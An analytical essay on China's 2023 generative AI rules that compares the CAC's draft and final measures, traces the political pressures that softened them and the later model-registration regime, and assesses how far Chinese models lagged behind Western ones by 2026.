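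Ding used translation to track how good Chinese models were. In May 2023 he covered SuperCLUE, a ranking of Chinese models run by university researchers. By the following spring he had devoted four issues of ChinAI to it, the fourth titled *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*. Such rankings are better evidence of a gap than a company's launch event, but they cannot separate the effect of regulation from the other causes on Ding's list.

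The clearest case of a dispute over compliance was Miaoya Camera, a portrait app whose name ChinAI also translated as "Fabulous Duck". It asked users for 21 photographs of their face and turned them into a digital double. Yicai Global's *China's Newest AIGC Hype Is About Youku's USD1.40 Miaoya Camera* dates the launch to 17 July, four days after the CAC published the final rules. The app cost 9.9 yuan, and one user waited an hour and 45 minutes behind almost 400 other people. According to China Daily (2023), users objected to an agreement that let the company use their content in any form and medium. On 20 July the company changed the agreement and promised to use the photographs only to create the digital doubles.

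Ding's issue of 21 August featured an account of the affair by the Privacy Guard Team at the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, which he recommends to anyone interested in Chinese data protection. *New AI-driven photo app wows China, but privacy fears loom* (2023), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, also linked the app to the new rules. But the company backed down nearly four weeks before those rules took effect, so the public complaints better explain its change of mind, perhaps helped by China's existing law on personal information.

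This fits Ding's earlier comment to *Asterisk* that pressure over privacy in China came from the public and was not imported from the West. He had translated Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University law professor who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro. But Chinese journalists can write much more freely about a company's misuse of photographs than about a chatbot's political censorship, so a newsletter built on their reporting will tend to show more of the misuse than of the censorship.

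ChinAI's medical issue of 28 August included a recommended link to a draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which Concordia AI had translated. The proposal was separate from the CAC's measures, much broader, and had no legal force. Ding called it remarkably ambitious and highlighted a duty to report security incidents to a government body and a "negative list" for certain AI products. Such lists usually name what needs special permission and leave everything else under lighter rules, whereas the CAC's April draft had required a security assessment for every public generative AI service.

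DigiChina published a forum on the proposal on 23 August, and Ding also passed on its caution that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into legislation and sometimes come to nothing. One team produced a draft law on personal information in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

In September ChinAI covered businesses that used large models (the market Ding had expected Chinese companies to favour) and then safety tests for Chinese models. Ding's podcast feed lists two later issues more directly related to regulation: "The State of Large Model Governance in China" on 4 December, and a review of 2023's ten main events in Chinese internet governance on 29 January 2024.

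## What the July rules changed, and what happened to model releases

The Interim Measures that the CAC released on 13 July were much milder than its April draft. Jia and Wang (2023) pointed out in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that the premier, Li Qiang, had met the heads of China's big internet companies the day before the release to encourage them. The table compares Huang and colleagues' translation of the draft with China Law Translate's version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023).

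| Subject | Draft Measures, April | Interim Measures, July |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Arguably covered (Article 2) | Exempt unless the mainland public gets a service (Article 2) |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
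| Real names | Users must give their real identities (Article 9) | No such clause |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months (Article 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, retrain with no fixed deadline, and report it to the authorities (Article 14) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty (Article 20) | No fine of their own; penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service (Article 21) |
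| Foreign services | No specific clause | The CAC can have them blocked (Article 20) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch (Article 6) | Only services able to sway opinion or mobilise people; no stated timing (Article 17) |

The change to the training data rules mattered most to developers. Under the draft, a single false page in a training set could have put a provider in breach, but the final text requires a provider to show that it tried to improve its data. This removed the requirement that Kendra Schaefer had thought would stop Chinese companies from training on the open internet. The Library of Congress reported that the final text also dropped the provider's responsibility for the legitimacy of its data sources, but Article 7 still requires data and underlying models "that have lawful sources".

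The exemption for research and internal use settled the doubt about whether the rules apply to laboratories that never offer a model to the public. It also covers uses such as a factory automating a process with a model. Sun and Zeng write in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account also supported companies supplying models to one another.

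Other concessions were smaller than they looked. The July rules dropped the real-name clause, and Jia and Wang concluded that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously. But the clause had only pointed to the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force, and the deep synthesis rules had their own identity requirement. The deleted fine had only been a fallback. You Chuanman, a law scholar in Shenzhen, told Bloomberg that a fixed three-month deadline for retraining could have been daunting, but its replacement, "promptly", might turn out to mean less than three months. The rules also added a duty to report unlawful output to the authorities.

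The final text also settled who could see the information about training data that Irene Zhang had compared with Baidu's publications. Under Article 19, providers must explain their data, labelling rules and algorithms to officials during an inspection, but users have no right to see any of this. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

The content rule in Article 4 barely changed. It still requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, and its list of banned material is nearly the same, with an added ban on harming the nation's image. "False information" became "fake and harmful information", which may exclude harmless errors such as a wrong date. The article now applies to users as well as providers. Article 9 still holds providers responsible as producers of the content, the liability that had worried Schneider and Welch in March.

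### Why the text softened

On 10 July 2023, three days before the final text came out, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. He describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world, such as ChatGPT, creates a problem. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities limit the acceptable answers. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue over solutions, and ministries bargain over the wording. Ideas can move back and forth between layers. Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was personally directing the AI rules, which left unusual room for debate.

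He thought the draft's requirement that data and output be truthful might be impossible to meet. Chinese scholars, companies and officials were discussing how to keep content controls "without squashing China's nascent generative AI industry". He did not predict the outcome, but he expected China's standing in AI and its prospects for growth to influence it. A note later added to the paper describes the final rules as significantly less restrictive.

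Schneider interviewed Sheehan about the paper in ChinaTalk's *How China Regulates AI* (2023), an episode released on 29 August. They discussed how companies, academics and the public come to influence important Chinese regulations. The interview gave a more complicated picture of who decides regulations than Schneider's March essay had.

A later history from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sheehan's institution, describes the pressures in more detail. China's economy grew only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. American export controls on advanced chips, imposed in October 2022, seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments to the draft, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, summed up the new mood in an article titled "Failing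 to develop is the greatest threat to security."

Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other technology companies among those whose input seems to have influenced the changes. They also report that the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period closed. Unless the other agencies made large changes afterwards, only critics who spoke up early influenced the rules, and much of the debate that Sheehan was still describing in July came too late.

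The CAC also had to issue the final text jointly with agencies that had other interests. The state planning agency, which is responsible for economic growth, signed second, ahead of five other ministries and agencies. Carnegie's history treats the order of signatures as a rough measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

Ding had expected this kind of retreat. Years later, ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* featured a Chinese writer, Chen He, who predicted that draft rules on AI companions would change significantly before adoption, as the Interim Measures had. Ding also predicted that officials would weaken a clause requiring training data to reflect Core Socialist Values, because it would be so hard to enforce.

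### Whether the censors gave way

*China's censors back down on generative AI*, first published in *The Diplomat* on 7 August by the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, ranked the measures among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. It argued that the CAC had rarely regulated a field with such intense international competition, and that the agency's security-first approach conflicted with China's ambitions to lead in AI. Angela Zhang, then director of the Center for Chinese Law at the University of Hong Kong, likewise told Bloomberg that the final text had "significantly watered down" the draft and signalled a tolerant approach.

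The opposing view is that the CAC dropped clauses it could hardly have enforced and kept the important one, which required a review of chatbots. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) reported on the day the rules were published that companies would still have to pass a security review and register their services. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject clearly falls into the narrower category of services that still needed a review.

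The two views are compatible because they are about different companies. Laboratories and suppliers of industrial software gained a great deal in July, while companies with public chatbots got easier rules on data but still depended on the CAC's goodwill. MERICS itself expected the regulator to remain wary of chatbots for the public while other parts of the government promoted AI in medicine and manufacturing. Frances Du, an investor quoted by Bloomberg, concluded that there would be more opportunities in products for businesses and more caution about products for consumers.

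### From filing to model registration

Article 17 of the Interim Measures relied on the existing assessment and filing procedures. The 2022 recommendation rules give a company ten working days after it starts operating to file, and Jia and Wang noticed that the final text of the Interim Measures no longer set an earlier deadline. Read literally, the text seemed to let a company open its chatbot to the public and file the algorithm the following week.

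In his second paper on Chinese regulation, for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Sheehan explained that in practice officials withheld acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe and secure. A company would submit its documents, officials would raise concerns, and the company would adjust the model and come back. At first the process was informal, with no published standards for what counted as safe enough.

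In October 2023 a Chinese standards body proposed a draft standard with numerical limits for training data and model answers. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and at least 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts, on subjects such as ideology, politics and race, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited the share of sensitive prompts that a model could refuse to answer, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot silent on politics. The final version, issued on 29 February 2024, sets requirements for training data, models, security measures and the assessment itself. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) says that it also gives regulators a reference for judging services.

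The result was model registration, which the CAC confusingly still calls "filing" in its notices. It uses "registration" for a separate procedure, in which local offices record apps that run on a model already on the list.

The July regulation did not itself require companies to obtain a licence before releasing a model, although TechNode (2023) reported that it did. Article 17 does not give the CAC power to grant or refuse permission, and Article 23 requires a permit only where another law already does. In practice, though, TechNode's description was close to the truth, because a provider that needs official acceptance before it can safely launch is in much the same position as a licence applicant. The provider may even be worse off, since it has no formal refusal to challenge if its filing goes unanswered.

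Many services now get through. In 2025, 446 generative AI services completed the national procedure and local offices recorded 330 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). That brought the totals to 748 services and 435 apps. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 services and 46 apps for January and February 2026, and a further Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 and 49 for March and April. If the CAC removed none, its lists held 868 services and 530 apps by the end of April. These figures rule out a near-total ban on public chatbots, but they do not include the companies still waiting, those that gave up, or the changes officials demanded.

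### The first public releases

Before the rules took effect, the public could not freely use the leading Chinese chatbots. Baidu had limited Ernie Bot to invited users since March. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, began external testing of its chatbot Doubao on 17 August, two days after the rules took effect, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*.

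The first approvals followed within two weeks. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) reported on 30 August that the CAC had cleared a handful of services, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone the next day. As Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, reported for *China Daily*, the first group consisted of:

- Baidu and ByteDance
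- the AI companies SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

By 4 September, according to a report that Sun and Zeng cite, eleven companies had completed their algorithm filings and received approval. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, were not in the first group. They were building AI into their cloud platforms, and Bloomberg noted that such products for businesses received less official scrutiny, which fitted Ding's forecast.

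Baidu opened its chatbot to the public about five months after the preview, and the first approved Chinese rivals to ChatGPT came nine months after ChatGPT's release. Regulation cannot explain all of that time. Baidu had started later than OpenAI, its March preview had gone badly, and a company may limit a new chatbot to testers because it makes mistakes or costs too much to run. But the launches came hours after the approvals became known, which suggests that at least some of the chatbots had been ready before then.

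Baidu kept developing Ernie during the months the public waited for it, and announced in June that it beat ChatGPT on several measures. But Robin Li said that opening Ernie Bot to the public would bring in a huge amount of user feedback, which Baidu would use to improve the underlying model. A long delay in release could therefore have held back the model's capabilities, though in 2023 the delay was probably too short for that to matter much.

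### How far behind Chinese models were by 2026

Three years later, researchers could measure the lag better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. He took the best open-weight model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

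That figure depends on which dates one compares. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time from then until Raschka's calculation. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. On that date, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi had scored higher on another Artificial Analysis index than every leading American model except Claude Opus 5.5.

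Other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may better reflect its performance on unfamiliar work. These comparisons exclude models that laboratories have not released.

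Even ten months is much less than the year and a half to two years that Chinese laboratories needed to match GPT-3. The gap narrowed while the Interim Measures, the content rule and model registration were all in force, which is strong evidence against the idea that censorship would "dramatically hinder" Chinese models. The narrower gap fits the milder half of Schneider and Welch's forecast, that China might end up slightly behind, but only if censorship caused the remaining lag.

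The evidence for that is thin. General benchmarks contain few questions about Chinese politics, so they would not show the damage that censorship does to answers on that subject. The rules apply to a model only once someone offers it to the mainland public, so a laboratory can train a stronger one without asking the CAC. Compliance still takes time and staff. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba had quite different legal duties to test models before release. The article, *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, treated regulation as a constraint on top of a shortage of chips.

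Chips are a more direct explanation for a lag in capability, because developers need them both to train models and to run them. According to Carnegie's history, the American controls had little effect at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and NVIDIA designed new ones that complied with the limits. The shortage was easier to see by July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026, in *Scientific American*) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot lacked capacity to serve customers, but a company with too few chips for its users also has fewer to spare for training.

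In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon faced neither Chinese censorship nor the chip controls, so a lag of a few months is not by itself evidence that either was the cause.
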